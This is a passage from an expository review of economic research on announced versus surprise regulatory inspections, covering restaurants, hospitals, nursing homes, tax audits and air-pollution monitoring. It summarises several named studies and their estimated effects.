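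Brazil's randomly assigned audits had a lasting effect, while Puerto Rico's scheduled audits did not. Avis and colleagues note this difference in scheduling, but nobody tested its effect within one country. The studies also made different comparisons. Avis and colleagues compared municipalities with and without a past audit, while Bobonis and colleagues compared audits at different points in the electoral cycle. Courts and newspapers may have mattered as much as the schedule.

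### Visits that can reveal only the current sale

Inspecting shops after the fact is of limited use in Rwanda. The tax authority requires shops to issue receipts from electronic billing machines, which send it a record of each sale entered. But a shop can leave a sale off the machine, and many customers don't ask for a receipt. A later check of the machine won't reveal the missing sale.

Eissa, Gerard and Zeitlin (2019), in *Impacts of an innovative audit strategy*, set out a trial of surprise visits to shops in the capital, Kigali. Over ten months, tax officers would stop customers as they left, ask to see a receipt and penalise the shop if there was none. The 631 firms in the trial fell at random into these groups:

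| Group | Firms |
|---|---|
| Two surprise visits a month on average | 284 |
| Four surprise visits a month on average | 91 |
| No surprise visits, but a reminder of the rules | 182 |
| No surprise visits and no reminder | 74 |

Officers told the shops in the first two groups how many visits to expect, two or four, but not when. This is close to Maschler's inspector leadership, in which the rate is public and the dates are secret. Comparing the two groups tests the effect of frequency when dates are unannounced. The third group lets researchers separate the effect of the visits from that of a stern letter. As in Chile, mystery shoppers measured violations independently, by buying goods and noting whether they received a valid receipt.

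Shops may also respond to their competitors' risk of being visited. A shop that records every sale may find it harder to raise its prices to cover the tax if a competitor still evades it. Eissa and colleagues therefore varied the share of a firm's close competitors that faced the visits, from about one in five to nearly all. The plan contains no results. Its main tests combine the two visit rates, and only 91 firms are at the higher rate, so the trial is better suited to testing whether such visits work than to comparing four visits with two.

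### Random targets and chosen targets

An inspector can randomize the date, the target, or both. At the plating works, the daily draw made the date unpredictable, but the regulator had already decided which works to watch. In Brazil, the lottery determined the municipality, and in the 2009 experiment the date was public. People who argue for "random inspection" often mean only one of these, and evidence that one works doesn't show that the other does.

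Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, studied the choice of which industrial plants to inspect in the Indian state of Gujarat. Working with the environmental regulator, they doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly.

They attribute this to poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. When the regulator chose, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, while it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year.

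A regulator can find more heavy polluters by following its suspicions than by inspecting at random, even if those suspicions are usually wrong. In an invented example, ten of a hundred plants pollute heavily, the rest have little to correct, and the regulator has ten extra visits. If it chooses plants at random, an average of one visit goes to a heavy polluter. If it visits plants it suspects and is right three times in ten, three visits do.

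Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator chooses which plants to inspect. In their simulations, visits the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting. They expect better monitoring to reduce emissions further.

The factor of three comes from the model, not directly from the trial, which made inspections both more frequent and more random. On its own, the trial's weak result could also mean that extra visits of any kind do little, but the evidence about whom the random visits reached makes poor targeting the more likely explanation. The study isn't evidence against surprise inspections, because the researchers didn't compare predictable dates with unpredictable ones.

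A regulator can target its inspections and still keep them unpredictable. Suppose it oversees ten factories, can inspect two a day, and imposes a $4,500 fine on any it catches dumping toxic waste. If it picks two of the ten at random each day, each factory has a one-in-five chance of inspection. The average fine for a day of dumping is then $900, so a factory that can save $1,000 by dumping will do so. Now suppose the regulator learns that four of the factories produce no toxic waste. It can pick at random from the other six, which raises the daily chance of inspection to one in three and the average fine to $1,500. That is more than the $1,000 saved, so no factory dumps, and the date of each visit is as hard to predict as before.

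If a regulator targets its inspections at suspects, inspectees may learn what arouses suspicion. A plant that knows it is in the half with less than one visit a year has little to fear from an inspection that detects only current violations, and a clever violator will try to get into that half. A regulator that visits only its suspects may also never find out that it suspects the wrong plants. Keeping some random visits addresses both problems, though a few trips will be wasted. How many to keep depends on how good the regulator's information is and how easily inspectees can manipulate it, and the Gujarat trial doesn't settle that.

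Random inspections can be productive when the inspector selects from a group with many problems to correct. California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26 percent. The study found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales.

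That comparison measures the effect of a visit on the workplace inspected. Every eligible employer had faced the possibility of a visit, so any improvement due to the general threat would appear in both groups and cancel out. Also, unlike dumped waste or a missing receipt, many safety hazards may have gone unnoticed by the employer. An inspector who points out an unguarded machine can prevent injuries for years, even if the visit was predictable.

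## Announced and unannounced inspections compared

Researchers usually study the effect of notice by comparing what inspectors find on announced and unannounced visits. If inspectors find more on unannounced visits, then warning lets inspectees correct or hide violations for the day. This comparison alone doesn't show how inspectees behave during the rest of the year, which is what a regulator most wants to change.

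### Restaurants that share a building

Los Angeles County inspects restaurants and food shops one to three times a year without notice. Hotels, grocery stores and food courts often contain several food businesses, each with its own inspections. An inspector who comes for one may check others the same day, and staff at the later ones may hear that an inspector is in the building.

Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, used this accident of scheduling to measure the effect of surprise. The study covers 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses between October 2015 and March 2018. Each business had at least one inspection on a day when the inspector checked no other business in the building, and at least one on a day when the inspector also checked a neighbour. This let Makofske compare each business with itself. Inspectors found 7.75 percent more violations when they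 checked only one business in the building, and 16 percent more of the most serious violations. The overall increase is small in absolute terms, about 0.28 violations on an average of 3.6.

The true effect of warning is probably larger than the measured effect. The records give the date of each inspection but not the time, so the same-day group includes the first business on each round, which had no warning. If every round covered three businesses, a third of that group would have had no warning, and the true effect would be 1.5 times the measured one.

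The comparison assumes that inspectors didn't single out a business because its hygiene was slipping. Makofske argues that most solo visits resulted from routine scheduling. The county inspects businesses with riskier food more often, and most of the buildings housed businesses from at least two risk categories, so their inspections were often due at different times. Accounting for each business's previous score also made little difference. The comparison also assumes that inspectors are equally thorough whether they visit one business or several in a building that day, although someone with four kitchens to check might hurry.

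Las Vegas inspection records allowed a stricter test because they include starting times, which show which business at a site the inspector checked first. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) examined 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants in casinos, hotels and shopping malls. Inspections of the other businesses began an average of 84 minutes after the inspector arrived. A restaurant received 21 percent more penalty points when it was inspected first than when it was inspected later, and 31 percent more citations for critical violations, those most directly linked to food poisoning.

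Makofske then separated the violations by how quickly staff could correct them.

| Type of violation | Example | Increase when the restaurant came first |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses in procedure | Not washing hands | 26% |
| Lapses in procedure and other quick fixes | Dirty work surfaces | 18% |
| Problems that take longer than a day to fix | Faulty plumbing, pests | 5% |

This pattern is hard to explain except by advance warning. A tired inspector at the end of a round might overlook violations, but would have no obvious reason to overlook dirty hands more than broken plumbing. The overall gap also stayed about the same when Makofske counted only later inspections that began within an hour of the start of the inspector's shift.

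Finnish inspectors of food factories announce only some of their visits. According to *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, 51 percent of announced inspections earned the top grade, compared with 38 percent of unannounced ones. The largest gaps were again in things that staff can correct quickly, such as work clothes and the tidiness of storerooms. Dairies were an exception, with slightly more top grades on unannounced visits. The announced and unannounced visits may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison of both kinds of visit to the same restaurants.

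### Inspections by appointment

Neither American study measured what restaurants do when they can rely on a warning. Makofske inferred that ending same-day rounds in Los Angeles would improve hygiene, because businesses that wanted to keep their usual scores would have to work harder. The pandemic provided a test of the opposite change.

In May 2020, Maricopa County in Arizona began using video calls to inspect kitchens that served or were near vulnerable people, such as those in hospitals and nursing homes. Inspectors had to arrange the calls in advance. They kept visiting most other food businesses in person without notice. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared 619 businesses that switched to video with 13,660 that didn't.

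An inspector can miss things on a video call, so a drop in recorded violations might not be due to advance notice. Makofske therefore began with five rules that inspectors check by measurement in either format. On a call, for example, the manager had to hold up a thermometer to show the temperature of the food or a test strip to show the strength of the cleaning solution. Violations of these rules fell by 53 percent on video and returned to their earlier level once surprise visits resumed. Nearly all of the drop came at the first video inspection, which suggests that managers fixed problems before the call. If they had been learning better hygiene from the calls, the improvement would have come later and lasted longer.

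Managers also seem to have expected good results from video inspections. Businesses in the county choose before each inspection whether to have their grade published. Among those that had sometimes agreed and sometimes declined, the share agreeing rose from 61 percent to about 77 percent for video inspections.

Compared with before the pandemic, recorded violations of all kinds were 41 percent lower on video and 28 percent higher on the first surprise visit afterwards, according to the April 2025 version of the paper. The county hadn't told businesses that surprise visits were coming back, so inspectors probably saw kitchens where standards had slipped. The rise was especially large among businesses that had agreed to publication for their last video inspection but declined it when an inspector arrived in person.

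This is the best evidence here that notice weakens deterrence as well as detection, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of notice from other causes. Managers may also have relaxed because inspectors see less through a camera. The pandemic was also unusually hard on hospital and nursing-home kitchens, and staff shortages could have lowered their standards more than those of the restaurants in the comparison group.

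### A null result in Danish hospitals

The evidence from hospital inspections is less clear. The Danish institute that accredits hospitals against a set of quality standards used to announce all its visits. Doctors complained that preparing for them took time away from patients, so the institute considered switching to surprise visits and funded a trial first.

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) recruited 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals for *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* and randomly assigned 12 to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. All 23 received a date for a meeting between their managers and the inspectors, and the researchers let them assume that the inspection would take place in the two days before the meeting. The inspectors came on those days at the 11 hospitals in the announced group, but arrived about three months early at the other 12.

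Teams of one doctor and one nurse rated each hospital department on 113 indicators and produced 16,202 usable ratings. They recorded full compliance in 96.0 percent of ratings on surprise visits and 96.5 percent on announced ones. After adjustment for the mix of indicators, the gap was 0.6 percentage points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.54). There was also no clear difference on the standards most critical to patient safety. The researchers had expected surprise visits to reveal about twice as much non-compliance, 10 percent of ratings compared with 5 percent on announced visits.

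The announced hospitals had three months to prepare, which is long enough for a hospital to rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff. Too little warning therefore can't explain the result, and it isn't enough to say that some standards are impossible to meet overnight. But the surprised hospitals also expected an inspection and might have begun to prepare for it, so the difference in warning between the two groups may have been smaller than it looks.

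A more convincing explanation is that hospitals had little reason to prepare. The researchers had agreed that the results would stay private and wouldn't affect accreditation. If the hospitals given notice carried on as usual, the trial compared two groups providing ordinary care. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt it, since politicians followed accreditation closely and hospitals in a region would probably have had to agree on such a strategy. They found no evidence of an agreement. But because the results would stay private, each hospital could have decided on its own not to prepare.

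The Danish trial measured compliance only by the judgement of the inspectors, who knew which kind of visit they were making. It had no independent check like the mystery shoppers in Chile, so it can't show whether the hospitals were really 96 percent compliant or the inspectors were lenient.

The trial was also less precise than its large number of ratings suggests, because ratings from the same hospital tend to be similar. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.3 percentage points less non-compliance on surprise visits to 2.5 points more, which rules out the 5-point difference the researchers had expected. But inspectors on announced visits found only 3.5 percent non-compliance, so an increase of a fifth, like the one in penalty points in Las Vegas, would be only 0.7 percentage points. The trial is therefore compatible with no effect, but also with a relative effect as large as any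 Makofske found for short warnings.

Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, looked for earlier research and found only three relevant articles. They also ran a small study in which Dutch nursing homes had an unannounced inspection and later an announced one. The unannounced visits didn't reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave inspectors a better view of the care itself. Announced visits were better for judging how the home was organised.

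The fixed order of the visits makes this null result hard to interpret. Inspectors on the second visit might have looked for the problems they remembered from the first, which would make the two lists of risks more alike. But homes might also have corrected some problems between the visits, which would make the surprise visit look more productive than it was.

### Patient deaths during inspection weeks

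Inspectors from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, arrive without warning every 18 to 36 months and stay for several days. A hospital can lose its accreditation if the results are poor. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied whether patients fared better during these visits in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*. They used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, covering patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

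Among patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about 290 deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks. The confidence interval only just excludes zero (0.01 to 0.22 points). The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5 percent of the changes this produced. The fall was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points.

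Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Infection rates, one of the things inspectors look at, didn't change measurably. In *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's account for Harvard Medical School, the researchers suggest that staff were generally more alert, and compare them to drivers who slow down when they see a police car.

The effect faded soon after the inspectors left. If the possibility of a surprise visit had kept hospitals at their best all year, the inspectors' arrival would have changed nothing. Hospitals can evidently do better than usual, at least for a few days. Fox News reported that major teaching hospitals would have 3,600 fewer deaths if they kept up the same improvement all year, which assumes that staff could stay as alert as they are during the inspection week.

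The study doesn't rule out a lasting effect from surprise visits because, as with the workplace inspections in California, any benefit from the general threat of a visit wouldn't show up in the comparison. The Joint Commission's switch from announced to unannounced visits in 2006 would provide better evidence, but Ehlers and colleagues report that studies of that period are inconclusive.

An unannounced visit stops being a surprise once staff notice it. The care that inspectors observe on the third day may therefore be better than the care patients normally get.

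### Notice and the size of the fine

Notice also affects how large a fine should be. Becker's argument for combining a very high fine with few inspections assumes that violators don't try to hide. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2016) credits Malik with showing in 1990 that the highest possible fine may not be best if violators can pay to avoid detection. A higher fine gives them more reason to hide, and money spent on hiding is a waste to society. Langlais added in 2008 that fewer inspections can make hiding less worthwhile, which may restore Becker's conclusion.

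In Dechenaux and Samuel's model, the regulator chooses between announced and surprise inspections. The best fine under surprise inspection is always the highest possible, even if hiding is costly, but a lower fine may be better under announced inspection.

An invented example shows how notice can make this difference. A firm lacks a legally required filter and has no time to install one before a visit. It can spend $4,000 to disguise the fault for a day, which cuts the chance that an inspector notices it from 100 to 50 percent. The regulator doubles the fine from $6,000 to $12,000 and halves the daily chance of a visit from 20 to 10 percent.

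| | Fine $6,000, 20% chance of a visit | Fine $12,000, 10% chance of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise: average saving from a disguise, per day | $600 | $600 |
| Surprise: average cost of the violation, per day | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Announced: average saving from a disguise, per visit | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Announced: average cost of the violation, per day | $1,200 | $1,000 |

Without notice, doubling the fine from $6,000 to $12,000 lets the regulator get the same deterrence from half as many visits. The firm would have to pay for the disguise every day, which is never worthwhile. With notice, the firm can wait until it knows that an inspector is coming, and the disguise becomes worthwhile at the $12,000 fine, though not at $6,000. Each visit then costs the firm $10,000 instead of $12,000, including $4,000 for the disguise. With half as many visits, the violation costs the firm less overall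 than it did under the $6,000 fine.

In theory, either announced or surprise inspections can produce more compliance, depending on the circumstances. *Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2019) finds this in a market with a few competing firms.

### What surprise costs

*Inspecting teams' and organisations' expectations regarding external inspections in health care* describes how regional authorities in Norway announce health inspections about eight weeks ahead. They ask for written procedures and an account of who is responsible for what, then use these to plan the visit, including interviews with managers and clinical staff. An inspector who arrives unannounced may find the manager away and the files locked up. The Danish inspectors reported no such trouble, but a small firm, unlike a large hospital, may not always have senior staff on duty.

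In the spring of 2020, inspectors in Maricopa County made many unannounced visits to restaurants that turned out to be closed, which a telephone call would have prevented. Surprise can also require more trips when restaurants are open. If a hotel has four restaurants, one inspector can surprise only the first on each trip, and would need four trips to surprise them all. Makofske suggests sending a team to inspect them at the same time, as Las Vegas occasionally did.

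Officials can also undermine surprise inspections by warning firms in return for bribes, which Dechenaux and Samuel model in *Announced vs. surprise inspections with tipping-off* (2014). The regulator can stop this by inspecting less often, but in one of their examples compliance then falls unless the official's pay goes up. A later paper, *Anti-Corruption Policies for Surprise Inspections*, adds that a crackdown on bribes paid to escape a fine encourages firms to pay for tip-offs instead. The best policy is sometimes to concentrate on tip-offs and tolerate some of the other bribery. These results come from models, and neither paper's argument depends on how common paid tip-offs are.

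Surprise visits might also strain relations with inspectees, who may take them as a sign of distrust or resent the disruption. Jena, one of the researchers behind the American mortality study, called the inspectors' arrival "an enormous fire drill for hospitals". The little evidence available is more reassuring. Danish inspectors reported positive reactions from managers and staff at hospitals they visited unannounced, although nothing was at stake in those visits. Klerks and colleagues found some evidence that surprise visits reduce the burden on nursing homes. Announced visits also impose a hidden burden, since staff may spend weeks preparing for them.

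Some agencies give partial notice. The Dutch health inspectorate generally visits unannounced, but *Publication of inspection frameworks* describes how the inspectorate tells providers that it will make surprise visits over the coming months on a particular theme, such as hygiene in operating theatres. This resembles the announced speed checks in East Flanders.

After a trial in 2017, Australia made short-notice assessment compulsory for all public and private hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, which gives 48 hours as an example of short notice. Two days gives managers time to rearrange their diaries and find the records. It is also far longer than the 84 minutes in which Las Vegas restaurants corrected many of their lapses, so short notice suits inspections of equipment, staffing and training better than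 inspections of handwashing.

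## Behaviour between inspections when the schedule is known

Inspection records show only how inspectees behave while an inspector is present. To study their behaviour at other times, researchers need a second source of data, such as the mystery shoppers in Chile, and few industries have one. In the United States, payroll records show how many staff each nursing home has on duty every day, and satellites measure the air around official pollution monitors even on days when the monitors are off. Researchers have used both to compare behaviour at times of high and low inspection risk.

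### How regular inspections are

Many American regulators keep the dates of their visits secret but return at fairly regular intervals. Gandhi and colleagues calculated the inspection hazard for nine programmes, which cover nursing homes, mines, restaurants in New York City, two kinds of subsidised housing, and makers of drugs, biological medicines, tobacco products, and food and cosmetics. In every programme, the time since the last inspection was a good predictor of whether the next one was close. The hazard varies greatly between programmes, with charts scaled to 60 percent a month for nursing homes but only 2 percent for drug makers.

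These curves average over all the sites in a programme, so the manager of one site may predict visits better than the curves suggest. Suppose a regulator visits half its sites every six months and the other half every 18 months. The combined curve makes a visit after six months look uncertain, although each manager knows whether to expect one.

### Nursing homes between visits

Each unannounced inspection of a nursing home takes a team of up to five people about five days. The team checks for more than 200 kinds of violation and finds five or six on average. The home must then submit a plan of correction, and inspectors return to check on it, nearly always within 20 weeks. A home that hasn't corrected its violations after six months can lose its federal contract. The government also publishes the findings, which carry the most weight in the home's public star rating.

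About three quarters of inspections take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. The chance of an inspection in a given week, if none has happened yet, stays low until about week 35 and then climbs steeply to around 10 percent.

Gandhi and colleagues tracked the effort of more than 15,000 nursing homes from 2017 to 2019 with a weekly index. It combines seven staffing measures, such as total hours and registered nurses' hours per resident, with the share of residents who are not physically restrained and the share not given antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to subdue people. Factor analysis, a statistical method, gives the most weight to measures that rise and fall together, so the index mostly reflects total staffing. The index is measured in standard deviations of a home's own effort in weeks 21 to 30 after an inspection, when the return visits are over and the next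 inspection is still unlikely.

Effort follows a U shape over the inspection cycle. It jumps during the inspection, stays somewhat high while inspectors may still return, and levels off after about 20 weeks. It then climbs again as the chance of an inspection rises, until the next one takes place. This climb is small, roughly 0.15 standard deviations. It adds at most about two and a half minutes of staff time per resident per day to an average of 3.8 hours, or about three hours of extra work a day in an average-sized home of 71 residents.

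Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles increase their effort sooner, which is good evidence that they respond to the schedule. For-profit homes respond more than non-profit ones. Gandhi and colleagues obtained inspection start dates through a freedom of information request and found that staffing rose on the first day of a visit, not in the three weeks before it, which is evidence against tip-offs as an explanation. Inspections that came ten weeks earlier than usual found about 0.1 more violations, on an average of seven, which suggests that some homes were not yet ready.

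### Patient deaths over the inspection cycle

Patients' survival follows the same U shape. Using records of 17 million nursing-home stays from 2013 to 2019, Gandhi and colleagues calculated that patients had, on average, a 95.9 percent chance of surviving the next four weeks. An increase in effort of one standard deviation is associated with 5.4 percent fewer deaths. Effort rises by only about 0.15 standard deviations before an inspection, which corresponds to roughly 0.8 percent fewer deaths, or three fewer deaths per 10,000 patients over four weeks.

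Most of the difference is among patients in their first three months in a home, many of whom have just left hospital. The pattern is just as strong over 12 or 26 weeks of follow-up, so the extra effort seems to do more than postpone deaths by a few days.

A home could produce the same pattern without improving its care if it admitted healthier patients before an inspection or discharged those close to death. To check this, Gandhi and colleagues predicted each patient's survival from age, diagnoses and other facts recorded before admission. Predicted survival hardly changed over the inspection cycle. They can rule out a change of more than 0.02 percent among all the patients in a home, and a smaller change could not explain the change in actual survival.

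Homes might still have selected patients in ways that the records don't show. In a further test, the researchers ignored which home each patient entered and looked only at the homes near the patient's address. Patients survived at higher rates when nearby homes were at points in the inspection cycle associated with better survival. A single home can't create this pattern by choosing its patients, though all the homes in an area could if they turned away the same people at the same time.

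It is less clear what keeps the patients alive. Two extra minutes of staff time may matter less than changes that payroll records don't capture, such as nurses following care protocols more closely. The index is a proxy for all of these, so the results don't show that hiring more staff alone would have the same effect.

### What changes during the visit itself

Nursing homes' staffing rises gradually before an inspection and much more during it. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, compared each home's daily staffing with its usual level for the same month and weekday. On the busiest day of an inspection, a home's nurses together worked about ten more hours than usual, and its nurse assistants about seven more. Admissions fell by 9 percent. Temporary discharges rose by 4 percent, mainly because homes sent patients to hospital and took them back within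 two weeks.

Nearly all these changes ended as soon as the inspectors left. The improvement in patient survival during accreditation visits to American hospitals ended just as quickly. Vaccination rates took about two weeks to return to normal because patients who had received a vaccine stayed vaccinated.

Chen and Dillender are less confident that the visits surprise homes. Inspectors don't have to report when a visit starts, and the recorded date can be wrong if the team arrives later than planned. Homes often set staff rotas in advance, so extra nurses on the first day could mean managers expected the inspectors. Temporary discharges and vaccinations also peaked before staffing did, which could suggest preparation. These doubts weaken the evidence from starting dates, but they hardly affect the interpretation of the slow climb, because a tip-off a few days before a visit can't explain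 effort that rises over several months.

Inspections can distinguish better homes from worse ones even though homes behave better during a visit. Chen and Dillender compared patients who happened to live nearer to a highly rated home with patients who lived nearer to a poorly rated one. They estimate that staying in a home with an above-median inspection rating reduces deaths within 90 days by about 5 percent. The link was stronger among homes that added fewer staff for the inspection. The ratings probably still exaggerate the everyday quality of most homes.

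### How effort responds to inspection risk

Gandhi and colleagues plotted average effort in each week of the cycle against the risk of inspection that week, leaving out the weeks when inspectors might return. The curve is concave, with effort rising fastest when the risk is low. If effort depends only on current risk, spreading the same total risk evenly across the weeks would produce the most effort.

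But homes also prepare for inspections in advance. A manager can't easily recruit nurses in a week, so extra effort in week 38 may be preparation for a likely inspection in week 45. This raises effort while the current hazard is still low, which could make the curve look concave even if homes responded in direct proportion to the risk over the next few months.

To allow for this, Gandhi and colleagues fitted a model in which homes plan ahead. Each week, a home chooses how much effort to make, knowing the hazard for that week and every later one. More effort reduces the number of violations that inspectors can expect to find, but only recent effort matters much. The home's expected performance depends on a running total, S, which the home updates every week:

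S this week = 0.75 × effort this week + 0.25 × S last week.

The current week's effort therefore counts for 75 percent, the previous week's for 19 percent and all earlier weeks together for 6 percent. The cost of effort rises with the square of effort, and the home pays a further cost if it changes its effort suddenly. With the estimated costs, a jump from the mid-cycle level to a higher one costs more than ten times as much in the first week as holding the higher level does once staffing has settled.

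These two features explain the timing of the climb. Homes gain by waiting until an inspection is close because much earlier effort does little to improve what inspectors see, but they start several weeks ahead because sudden changes are expensive. The model closely reproduces the average climb, and it gives similar results when the researchers fit it separately to states with frequent inspections, states with less frequent ones, and California.

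### Simulating other schedules

Gandhi and colleagues then used the model to simulate other schedules. The table shows how many lives the threat of inspection would save each year, compared with no inspections.

| Schedule | 25% fewer inspections | Current number | 25% more inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 576 | 771 | 973 |
| Current pattern | 661 | 886 | 1,112 |
| Constant hazard | 735 | 978 | 1,225 |

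With the current number of inspections, a constant hazard, where the chance of an inspection doesn't depend on the time since the last one, would save 92 more lives a year than the present pattern, an increase of 10 percent. An earlier version of the paper, from November 2025, estimated a 12 percent gain. Fully regular inspections would save 12.9 percent fewer lives than the present pattern. Making the timing unpredictable would therefore achieve about as much as inspecting 10 percent more often.

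The two changes also reinforce each other slightly, since inspecting 25 percent more often saves another 226 lives under the current pattern and 247 under a constant hazard. With a fixed date, the added risk of inspection falls in a week when homes are already making so much effort that more would be very expensive.

The unpredictable schedule was only simulated, and no state in the study inspected nursing homes at a constant hazard. The estimate therefore assumes that homes would respond to an unfamiliar schedule as the model predicts. They would also have to notice that the schedule had changed, which might take years when visits are about a year apart. The published margin of error, from 88 to 96 additional lives, covers uncertainty about the model's parameters but not the possibility that the model is wrong.

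A constant hazard would also break the law, because with visits about a year apart on average, more than a quarter of the gaps between them would exceed the legal maximum of 15 months. A state could cap the gaps, but that would make late visits predictable again and probably reduce the gain.

A field trial could test whether staffing responds as predicted, but the effect on deaths would be hard to detect. The survival rate implies well over half a million deaths a year among nursing-home patients, and that number varies by several hundred a year through chance alone, far more than the predicted effect of 92 deaths.

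In other ways, the simulation may understate the value of inspections. It counts only the effort that homes make because they expect a visit, not the benefits of correcting violations or publishing the results. It also assumes that behaviour would stay the same in the weeks when a return visit is possible.

### What the regulator would lose

Irregular inspections leave some homes unvisited for a long time, so the regulator knows less about them. Gandhi and colleagues measure the regulator's average information on a scale where 100 percent means knowing every home's current quality exactly. They estimate that irregular inspections would lower it from 56.3 percent to 54.8 percent, a relative loss of 2.7 percent, while fully regular inspections would leave it almost unchanged.

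The loss looks small partly because the scale includes 46.7 points for each home's permanent quality, which a regulator eventually learns under any schedule. Only the other 9.6 points depend on when inspections take place, and inspecting at a constant hazard would lose 1.5 of them, or about 16 percent.

But the current schedule isn't very informative about recent changes either. Quality changes so quickly in the model that an inspection retains only about a quarter of its value as a guide to recent changes after three months, and about 6 percent after six. Gandhi and colleagues calculate that a regulator would have to value one percentage point of information as highly as about 62 lives a year to prefer the current schedule to a constant hazard.

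### Air monitors on a published calendar

Nursing homes can only guess when the next inspection will come, but for many years anyone could look up when American air monitors would run. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust, and state and local agencies operate the monitors. If an area exceeds a limit, the state must impose stricter and often expensive controls on the area's industry, and may lose federal money for roads. The inspectee is therefore the whole area, including its government and polluters.

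Many air pollution monitors collect particles on a filter, which a technician must fetch and send to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that such a monitor cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day. The EPA let many sites use the cheaper schedule and published the dates for the whole country before each year began.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study pollution on the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. A NASA satellite passes over the United States at about 10:30 every morning and estimates the amount of particles in the air from the sunlight they block. Zou examined the 10 km by 10 km area around each of 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Weather and traffic have no natural six-day cycle, and the monitored day falls equally often on each day of the week. If nobody responded to the schedule, monitored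 and unmonitored days should therefore be equally polluted on average.

Pollution was about the same on all five unmonitored days, and 1.6 percent higher than on the monitored day. That is roughly the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Zou then looked for the same gap in places where nobody had a reason to respond to the monitoring schedule.

| Monitoring sites | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
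|---|---|
| Particle monitors that run every sixth day | 1.6% |
| Particle monitors that run every third day | Less than 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Particle monitors that run every day | None detected |
| Monitors on the same calendar for pollutants without a legal limit | None detected |
| Sites that later closed, while still running every sixth day | 2.1% |
| The same sites after closing | None detected |

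For sites with daily monitoring and sites whose monitors had closed, Zou compared pollution on days when a one-in-six-day monitor would have been on with pollution on days when it would have been off. The results from closed sites are especially convincing because they compare the same places before and after closure. Pollution dropped on scheduled days while the monitor was operating, but this drop disappeared after it closed, even though the six-day calendar continued.

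After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have been running and hardly changed on the others. The gap therefore arose because polluters had been emitting less on monitored days, not because they had been moving emissions to unmonitored ones. In Chile and Rajasthan, by contrast, violators moved to other markets or roads.

### When and how areas held back

Areas responded most when they were in danger of breaking the limit. Zou found a gap of more than 7 percent when the previous month's particle level had been above the annual limit, then 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Zou found no detectable gap when the level had been far below the limit. Readings from earlier months made little difference.

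This timing suggests that local governments were involved, since factories don't usually have access to the previous month's readings. Many local agencies issue air-quality warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Among 6,232 warnings from 2004 to 2013, agencies were about 10 percent more likely to start one on a monitored day. The monitoring schedule seems to have influenced only about 100 of them, so warnings can't explain the whole gap. But they are direct evidence that some agencies timed their actions to the schedule.

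Gaps were also larger in counties with many wood-product factories, which typically run at about 60 percent of capacity and can shift production between days. Coal power plants emit large amounts of particles too, but they often run around the clock and can't easily slow down for one day in six.

A gap of 1.6 percent has little effect on most areas' results, but it matters more near the limit. If particles at ground level varied in proportion to the satellite measurements, an area with a 7 percent gap and a recorded average of 15 micrograms, exactly at the limit, would have a true average of nearly 15.9, about 6 percent over it.

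### Monitors that stop before bad days

The agencies that run the monitors can also avoid recording a high-pollution day by turning a monitor off. The EPA typically accepts a monitor's data if the monitor collected at least 75 percent of required samples each quarter, and ignores the missing days. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, studied whether agencies use this allowance to skip days when they expect high pollution.

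Mu and colleagues began with a pollution monitor in Jersey City, across the river from New York. In September 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, which caused days of traffic jams. The monitor was not running for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment fault. The researchers then looked at 21 pollution warnings in the city between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally collected 88 percent of the data it was supposed to, but it collected 28 percentage points less on the days of the warnings.

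Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors that were supposed to run continuously, in 167 counties with similar warning systems. With so many tests, some monitors would look suspicious by chance, so they compared each monitor's drop in data on warning days with its drop on randomly chosen dates and corrected for the number of tests. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in at least 14 metropolitan areas. Within the same state, a monitor was 64 percent more likely to be suspicious if its county was already over a pollution limit.

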